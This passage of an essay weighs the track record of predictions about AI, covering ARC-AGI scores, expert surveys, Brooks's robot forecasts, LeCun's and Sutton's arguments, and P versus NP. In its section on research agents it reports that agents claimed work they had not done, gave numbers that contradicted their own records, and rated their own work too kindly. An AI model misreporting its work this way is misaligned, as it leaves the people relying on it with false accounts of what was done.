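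Part of the failure came from the way the test ran the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were surprised by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved open problems in mathematics. The score tripled when they let the model keep its reasoning from move to move and summarise it when it grew too long. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol now finished all six levels.

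ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the next jump on 3 September. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. This text was close to the explicit, abstract programs that Chollet had wanted networks to work with.

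The 2026 competition results came out on 4 December, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores so far are:

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 | 76% to 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Below 1% |
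| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard setup, so nearly 30 points depend on software around the model. Anyone who asks whether "the network" can do the task has to decide how much of that software to count as part of it.

Small networks have also done better than the argument about dense sampling implies. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model learned from only about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples in the test puzzles but not the test answers, and solved 44% of the public test set. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on that version's public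 leaderboard in 2026.

Models took more than five years to score above 75% on the first ARC test, at most 21 months on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3 if they were allowed to keep their reasoning. The initial scores below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were good evidence about the models of the time, but they were out of date by September. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Low initial scores on that test would likewise be good evidence only about the models of early 2027.

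## How often were confident negative claims right?

Most of the claims discussed so far are well known because they turned out to be wrong. People have much less reason to bring up the claims that held up, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the failures alone.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a writer finds 40 confident negative claims from the 2010s that have since failed, and prints them in a list. How bad that looks for the people who made such claims depends on how many they made altogether:

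| Claims made | Failed | Held | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 1,960 | 2% |

The list of embarrassing quotations is identical in all three cases. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by picking examples because of how they turned out.

Events can refute a claim that AI will never do something, but they can't confirm it, so anyone who counts only the settled claims of this kind will find that nearly all of them failed.

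The same effect applies to optimists. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and sceptics have quoted him ever since. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the forecasts of that period for the funder Open Philanthropy. He found real hype between about 1956 and 1973, but thought that people who retell the famous predictions commonly exaggerate it.

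In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic by gathering 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third said it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and the experts' dates were much like the non-experts'. But Armstrong and Sotala could use only published predictions, and people with no strong opinion about the future of AI seldom publish one.

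It is better to put the same questions to a large group before anyone knows the answers, and then keep every reply.

### The same questions, several times over

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about future AI progress since 2016. For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. They asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a second survey with almost the same questions. For the third, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues widened the invitation to six conferences and journals and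 added some milestones.

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

(Other surveys gave similar dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used an easier definition and got a median of 2040, and a separate 2019 survey, which Horowitz and others reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), got 2060.)

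Each respondent gave three estimates for a milestone, such as the years by which they gave it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

A median of 2030 means the panel gave AI an even chance of doing the task by then, so it isn't a claim that AI can't do the task before 2030. The panel's confident negative claim covers the earliest years, by which it gave AI less than a 10% chance.

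The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When Grace's team asked in 2016 about all *occupations* rather than all *tasks*, the date moved from 2061 to 2138. In 2023, some people were asked to name the year with an even chance, and their answers came out at 17 years. Others were asked to give the chance for particular years, and their answers came out at 34 years. Many respondents evidently had no settled view before they were asked.

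### How the milestones turned out

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander graded the first two panels in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found no consistent bias in the 2016 panel, which had put six milestones too early and six too late. But the medians he used for 2016 differ from the published ones. For example, he says the panel expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, the year he says it happened, while the published median is 2026.

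Alexander counted eleven milestones as reached, at least nine of them earlier than the paper's median forecasts. So the 2016 panel was somewhat too pessimistic about language and code. It expected some other milestones too early, including folding laundry as fast as a shop worker and beating the best players of Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult.

The 2022 panel did much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived before its median dates and none came late. Eight of the nine fell outside its 90% range, so the panel had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Three of the nine had already happened when the panel made its forecasts. For example, the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the panel predicted that achievement for 2027.

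Perhaps the respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so interpreted the question as asking for something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met all five, according to Alexander's judges.

Excluding the three old achievements, at least five of the other 29 milestones arrived before the panel's 10% date. If the panel had been well calibrated, only about three of the 29 would ever have done so, and these five did so within about a year. Most of them came from a single product, though, so this was closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones. The panel also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

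Several of the hardest items have resolved since Alexander wrote. The table below takes the 2016 and 2023 medians from the papers and the 2022 medians from Alexander, so small differences between rounds mean little.

| Milestone | 2016 median | Later medians | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 (2022 panel) | 2019 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2025 (2022 panel) | 2021 |
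| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 (2022 panel) | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2027 (2022 panel) | 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 2037 (2022 panel), 2045 (2023 panel) | 2026, in part |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 (2023 panel) | 2026 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | 2027 (2022 panel) | Not by 2023 |

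The Putnam is a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, where the best human score was 90. That exam had been public for a year, but in December a system from the start-up Axiom solved all 12 problems in the new contest, some of them after the contest had ended. The 2016 panel's forecast was off by about 25 years, while the 2022 panel's was off by only about two, its best result on a hard item.

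The theorem milestone is harder to grade because of its wording. In 2016 Grace's team asked when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove publishable theorems, "including generating the theorems to prove." AI now proves publishable theorems, but the best-known results of 2026 answered questions that mathematicians had posed, so it is still unclear whether AI meets the requirement to generate the theorems itself.

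The 2023 panel gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem by 2050. The median forecast in the next round, which surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, 23 months after that survey. The survey's wording requires a system to solve the problem without further human input, so a strict grader would want to know how much people helped. Even so, the median forecast was more than 25 years too late.

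The date had moved later between the two rounds, during a year of rapid progress in AI mathematics. The 2023 panel put the famous open problems 27 years away, and the 2024 panel put them about 30 years away. Alexander suggests that forecasters may choose 30 years because it makes a task sound hard but not impossible, and they will probably have retired before anyone can complain. People in the energy world joke that fusion power is always 30 years away, and the writer Charles Platt noticed the same habit in forecasts of advanced AI. Alexander found that the typical milestone date slipped by three years between 2016 and 2022. It would have slipped by six if people had repeated the same number of years, and by none if they had kept to their original dates.

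### Tournaments and benchmarks

AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, so people with a record of good forecasts might have done better. The site Metaculus scores players' predictions of thousands of events. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of its yes-or-no questions by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula based only on how often similar things had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. The forecasts were still useful for AI, but less so, possibly because the AI questions were harder.

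The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that asks the same questions of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of the forecasts below come from its reports *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The others come from Todd, who is on the panel.

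| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a set of very hard programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
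| Yearly rate of revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Every forecast in the table was too low. The third row is especially awkward because the best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, but METR added a much stronger model to its chart on 8 May, before the survey had finished. Todd says his FrontierMath forecast was more bullish than most.

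Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. He couldn't tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also read percentages too literally. Early gains look tiny on many benchmarks, but a rise from 2% to 4% may be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points next year will predict far too little progress.

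Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were generally a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take between six and 18. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, also ran ahead of events. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the quantities it forecast were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. That is a much smaller error than putting the Millennium problems in 2054.

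Short-term accuracy doesn't settle long-term arguments, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025's progress about equally well. Much of their disagreement was about what benchmark scores would lead to in the wider world, which one year's scores couldn't resolve.

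The cautious forecasters have been right so far about the economy. Most of the panel expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one.

### Brooks's no-earlier-than dates

Rodney Brooks has kept the most useful individual record of negative forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most of the entries say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which amounts to claiming that it can't happen before then. Because he published the whole list in advance, he couldn't quietly drop the predictions that failed.

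Two of his reviews cover 2026: Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and a clear-out from the summer, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. His claims about household and care robots have held up very well:

- **Care of the elderly.** Brooks said that no robot would give an old person physical help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet, before 2028. He has already marked this as correct, 18 months early, because he knows of no robot that can reliably do even one of them.
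- **Delivery to the door.** He ruled out deployed robots that carry a parcel from the van into the house before 2028, and has called this early too. A car maker and a robot company filmed a humanoid robot delivering a package in 2019, and Brooks thinks the field is not much closer to making that film a reality. The food-delivery robots on some pavements still need a person to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator for emergencies.
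- **Getting around a home.** He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026 of a robot that could cope with the steps, clutter and narrow gaps of almost any American home, and no product before 2030. He says that there has still been no such demonstration.

Robot companies would dispute the last point. In April 2025, for example, Physical Intelligence showed wheeled robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to them. But those robots can't climb steps, which Brooks had specified. He also knows the subject, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes.

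These successes should count for somewhat less, because a "no earlier than" claim is wrong only if the event happens before the date given. If Brooks had written that nobody would colonise Mars before 2019, he would have been right, but the claim would have been uninformative. He admits that some of his correct dates were far too optimistic. In 2018 he hoped that the ageing of the population would push governments to fund research on care robots, but he now expects such robots much later than 2028. His dates still have some value because other people were promising these things sooner.

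Brooks also scores his own predictions. This makes no difference for most items, because their outcomes are undisputed (robots do not bathe the elderly, for example), but it matters a great deal for driverless taxis.

### The taxi dispute

In the 2018 list, Brooks predicted that a big American city would get a driverless taxi service no earlier than 2032 if passengers could get in and out wherever they liked, even if the service covered only part of the city.

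Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. A car with nobody at the wheel takes passengers where they ask to go, though it may stop a short walk from the exact address. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that the company was giving more than half a million rides a week. On an ordinary reading, the claim failed more than seven years before its date.

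Brooks doesn't accept this. He has a special category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but aren't what people were promising at the time. In 2018, he argues, the promise was a car that would drive itself, and Waymo's cars rely on three groups of people:

1. Customer agents talk to passengers who report a problem.
2. Remote staff look at a car's situation and tell it what to do, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power.
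3. Gig workers go out to the car for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open, for about $20.

Brooks has good evidence that the second group matters. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The company explained that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for "a confirmation check". The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many asked at once that the replies came late. Brooks infers that too few people were on duty to answer them.

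The original wording still counts against him, because he wrote "driverless" and a Waymo has no driver in the front seats. The remote staff answer questions and give instructions, but the car does the steering and braking, just as a taxi driver who radios the office about a closed road is still driving the taxi.

Brooks also uses the looser meaning elsewhere. Another of his predictions says that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In his summer review he decided to count services with remote helpers, as long as no safety driver sits in the front. This put his prediction at little risk, since Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and was aiming for ten in 2026. But if Waymo's service counts as driverless for this prediction, it also counts for a prediction about a single city.

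So the 2032 claim has failed as he wrote it. A narrower claim, that no taxi service will run without remote help before 2032, is still open. It matters because the service may never be cheap if every thousand extra cars need many extra helpers. The expansion has also had setbacks. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after several cars drove into a construction closure, and the company then paused driverless freeway trips across the country.

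In the same year that Brooks made these mostly accurate forecasts about robots, he also judged AI programming to be extremely far off, but a useful programming tool arrived three years later. His pessimism was much more accurate about robots than about programming. The comparison is unusually clean because he had the same temperament and decades of experience in both cases.

### Promises that failed

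Optimists have also been wrong many times. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

On a narrow reading, Hinton was not far off. In January 2020 Google researchers reported that their system had beaten all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But a radiologist also decides which scan a patient needs, compares it with older ones, discusses it with other doctors and takes responsibility for the result. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. If students had followed his advice, there would now be a serious shortage of radiologists.

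Car makers and technology companies did worse. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for commercial ride services by 2021, and in 2022 it closed the venture developing its self-driving system. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Brooks notes that in mid-2026 Tesla's taxis still had a person in the car or in another car close behind. General Motors got further with Cruise, which ran a driverless service in San Francisco. But one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and the company shut the service down the next year.

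By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had graded five prominent forecasts in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and marked four as missed. The four were Hinton's forecast, Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, the claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. The fifth, which the site marked as a hit, was a forecast of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

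The selection effect also lowers the optimists' success rate of one in five, because the site, by its own account, collects the "loudest" predictions. The misses also vary widely in size. Amodei said in March 2025 that his 90% would take three to six months, and his own company reached that share in September 2026, about a year late.

### Where pessimists and optimists went wrong

These records are too small and uneven to give one failure rate for negative claims, and a single rate would hide the most useful pattern. Between 2016 and 2026, people mostly underestimated what AI could soon do on a computer and mostly overestimated what robots and cars could soon do in the physical world.

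The clearest evidence comes from forecasts the same people made for different tasks. The 2016 panel expected AI to fold laundry four years before it could write a good history essay, but the essay came first. The researchers knew both fields reasonably well, and general pessimism or optimism about AI can't explain why they were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about essays.

There are good reasons for the difference. A program can attempt a mathematics problem a million times overnight, and a wrong answer does almost no harm. A robot learning to lift someone out of bed can't practise that way, and it has no equivalent of the web to learn from. Once a program works, its owner can copy it to any number of computers, while each new robot needs motors, repairs and somewhere to charge.

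The pattern has exceptions on both sides. Driverless taxis are physical, and they beat Brooks's date by years, perhaps because driving is mostly a matter of seeing and deciding, and a car needs only to steer, speed up and slow down. Angry Birds runs entirely on a computer, yet the 2016 panel expected AI to beat its best players by 2019, and it hadn't done so when Alexander checked in 2023. (Hardly anyone was trying, which may be the whole explanation.)

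Predictions about what AI can do also have a different record from predictions about how it will be deployed. Hinton was nearly right about how well a network could read a mammogram, but badly wrong about how hospitals would use it. A hospital has to consider who is liable for a missed tumour, how the software fits with its other systems, and whether patients will accept it, and a higher-scoring model does not by itself make these problems easier.

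But the rule that deployment is slow is no more reliable than the one about robots. Companies adopted AI faster than the superforecasters expected, as the revenue figures show. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected. People adopt a tool quickly when they can try it on their own work and discard the bad results. Handing over a whole job takes much longer, because someone else has to agree to rely on the results.

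## What does the record imply for arguments made today?

People still make impossibility claims, and many rest on the same kinds of reasoning as the claims that failed. Five questions help to spot a weak one:

1. Does it name a task and a test? Von Ahn's claim about translation did, so anyone can grade it. Nobody can tell when Karpathy's "really, really far away" ran out.
2. Does it rule out every method or only one? Fortner was right that the old approach to speech recognition had stopped improving, but another approach succeeded a year later.
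3. Does it rest on what current systems get wrong? Marcus and Davis reported GPT-3's blunders accurately, and today's leading models no longer make them.
4. Would more data, computing power, tools or written steps remove the obstacle? Ordinary text supplied much of Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia, and written steps let transformers solve problems they can't solve in one pass.
5. Who has tried, and with which system? In 2020 researchers were still citing a failure from 2017 as a fact about current systems.

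A claim can do badly on all five and still be true. Someone who predicted in 2016 that no robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop worker by 2023, because none could yet, would have been right for a poor reason.

Naming a test in advance also prevents what Aaronson, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), calls a "shell game", in which people respond to each success by denying that they ever doubted AI could do it and naming a new feat that would really impress them.

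### Research that a program can't grade

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but note that many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI doing AI research by itself, and that most tests cover only the parts of research that are easy to check.

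*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two attempts to test the rest. In each, the researchers gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, so the agent couldn't look up the answer, and that paper's authors graded the result. The questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect failures in a certain kind of neural network.

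Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a report from Nature's publisher, says the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. It completed hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and wrote convincing literature reviews. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed, and judged its own work too kindly. It also left much of its time and computing unused. The authors gave the two papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. A second model with different software around it failed in the same ways.

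This argument does well on the five questions. It specifies a task, a test and a system. The researchers claim only that agents "cannot yet" do such research, and they plan to repeat the test with better models. Kapoor went further in the Nature report, saying that full automation of open-ended research was still a long way off, but two papers are not enough to support that. Another researcher replied that tighter software around the model would fix some of the problems. That is plausible for leaving computing power unused, but less so for choosing a bad hypothesis. The graders knew their subject better than any reviewer would, though they may have preferred answers that resembled their own.

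Larger tests gave similar results. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on directions that scientists at American national laboratories had suggested from their own unpublished work. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions. Worse, 114 failed an integrity check, usually because the agent claimed work it hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. Tools could help reduce these failures, since a program can compare a paper with the experiment log.

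*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a failure that the lack of an automatic check can't fully explain. Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique that would match one from a recent human paper, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents had a clear score to improve, since a program can easily measure whether a training technique works, but they still didn't find a good enough idea. This was only one technique, however, and another might have been easier to discover.

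Choosing what to work on is a smaller task, and models are poor at that too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and counted how often a model preferred the same one as experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test used only their strong preferences. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with the team's estimate of 77% for a human researcher.

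With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Nobody can know which proposal in a pair would have led to better research, so a model that disagrees with the researchers isn't necessarily wrong.

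*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly gets around this by testing proposals against later research. It gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models identified the right tasks and general methods but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the unusual ones lowest, which suggests that these were not good ideas that people had missed.

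Any test that can score 90,000 proposals automatically could also be used to train models. A developer could reward a model for predicting next year's papers, just as human preferences provided a training objective for writing condolence letters. The model might learn only what is fashionable, but even that would improve on most of its current ideas. The gap is well established for the models of 2026, and nobody has given a good reason to think it will be permanent.

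### World models and learning on the job

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left at the end of 2025 to start a company. He thinks large language models will not lead to human-level AI. In his view, a machine needs a *world model*, which predicts the results of possible actions so that the machine can compare them before choosing one.

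LeCun has given several arguments for this, and some now look wrong. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Models that could answer such questions were in public use about a year later.

In talks in 2023 he also gave a mathematical argument. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

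$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

At one error per thousand tokens, the formula implies that a model writing 10,000 tokens would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. Yet reasoning models write chains of thought longer than that and solve more problems because of it. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from an error, but a model can detect that a line of reasoning has gone wrong and go back. Reinforcement learning on the existing design fixed much of the problem, which LeCun had said only a major redesign would fix.

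His argument about data is better. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about 20 megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind learn to reason well, so the comparison doesn't show that text is insufficient for reasoning, though it is more persuasive for physical skills.

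LeCun's alternative, world models, has had some success in robotics. In June 2025, his then-colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan movements for robot arms in laboratories that weren't in its training data, and the arms usually picked up an unfamiliar object and put it in the right place. This is good evidence for world models in robotics, but it doesn't show that language models can't do the same.

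LeCun's broad claim has no agreed test, since people define human-level AI differently. It also rules out only language models, and what counts as a language model keeps changing. Today's models learn from pictures, train by trial and error, and run programs. If one of them reached human level, he could reasonably argue that it was no longer just a language model.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what happens when it acts. He said that a model in ordinary use makes no predictions about the world that events could correct, and has no goal that would make one outcome better than another. Patel replied that models were already winning gold medals in mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics only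 requires working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned from experience.

Sutton is right that models have a weakness in learning from experience. Developers normally fix a model's weights before release, so the model doesn't get better at a job by doing it for six months, as a new employee would. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still thinks this limits how productive the models are.

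Experiments also suggest that leaving training switched on isn't enough to solve the problem. In 2024 Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of small image-sorting tasks, one after another. Standard networks gradually got worse at learning anything new, and their accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The network stayed able to learn when the researchers kept resetting a few of its least-used units to random values.

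That makes Sutton's objection look more like an engineering problem than a permanent barrier. Agents can already overcome part of it by keeping notes and reading them the next day. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped GPT-6.2 Astra a great deal in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a game is much shorter than a career, and notes have not yet given any model the judgement that people gain from years in a job.

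### Robot hands

In March 2025 Rodney Brooks predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." This is one of his five predictions for the following decade, and he will review them every year until January 2036. He also urges himself to predict only in fields he knows, having once nearly published a forecast that Bitcoin would fall to $200.

Brooks explained his reasons that September in an essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Many robot companies hope to train their machines on videos of people using their hands, but a video doesn't record what the hands feel. He described an experiment in which a woman lit a match, then tried again after researchers had numbed her fingertips. The second attempt took about four times as long, although she could still see and her muscles and brain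 worked as before.

Brooks's prediction has a date, and "deployable" sensibly excludes one-off demonstrations. But "pathetic" is too vague to grade, and Brooks will be the judge. He could fix this by naming tasks in advance, such as buttoning a child's coat or finding a key in a full bag by feel, and stating how fast a product on sale would have to do them.

Unlike most of the claims that failed, this claim rests on a specific obstacle that people can't easily remove. Companies have to collect data about touch themselves, and they need robot hands that are sensitive, strong, cheap and durable. Many well-funded companies are trying, so lack of effort doesn't explain the slow progress.

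Brooks has been right about robots before, and his argument is the most likely of those discussed here to hold. But it could be accurate now and still fail within ten years. Karpathy's list of what computers couldn't see in a photograph was also accurate in 2012.

### A theorem about learning

Some critics claim to have proved that human-level AI is out of reach. In 2024 Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five colleagues published *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argued that creating human-like AI by machine learning is *intractable*, meaning that the computing it requires grows so fast that nobody could ever supply enough. The proof goes roughly like this:

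1. Treat human behaviour as a probability distribution over pairs, each made of a situation and a suitable response.
2. Let an engineer take samples from this distribution and use any learning method at all.
3. Ask only for a program of limited size that responds suitably a little more often than chance.
4. Any method that could do this efficiently for every such distribution could also efficiently solve a problem that is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as a large family of search problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.
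5. So if those problems have no efficient solution, which most experts believe, neither does human-like AI by learning.

This argument would be much stronger than a list of failures because it covers every learning method and doesn't depend on any current system's mistakes.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He pointed out that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution. The fourth step needs a method that works for every distribution, including ones designed to be as hard as possible, but an engineer only needs a method that works for the distribution of actual human behavior. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that this particular distribution is hard to learn, and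 allow for the built-in tendencies of real learning systems, which make some patterns much easier to learn than others.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human. If one replaced situations with photographs and responses with the names of the objects in them, the same steps would show that learning to recognise objects is intractable, which is plainly false for real photographs. A defender could correctly reply that nobody knows what regularities in human behaviour would make it easier to learn, but models learned the regularities of language in pretraining even though nobody knew them well enough to write them down.

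### P versus NP

The search problems in van Rooij's proof are also the subject of P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science. Suppose someone wants to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Nearly all experts think the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

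They disagree about whether AI is close to doing so. Lance Fortnow, who has studied the problem for decades, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible efficient program fails, including every neural network with every possible setting of its weights. He thinks nobody has a good approach to that, and compares language models working on it to a crowd of cavemen trying to reach the moon.

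Aaronson (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same few weeks. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he wrote that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He had two main reasons.

One was a result called VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the problem in which programs may only add and multiply. As Aaronson explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), experts had considered it a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow described Anthropic's version, which shows that for one particular formula, the *permanent* of an *n* × *n* grid of numbers, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

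$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some constant *c* greater than zero. This eventually exceeds *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power of *n*, which is what the theorem requires.

The other reason was OpenAI's proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large *n* × *n* matrices (grids of numbers) grows roughly as *n* to the power 9/4. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true power was 2. Aaronson had never expected a proof that it was more than 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP.

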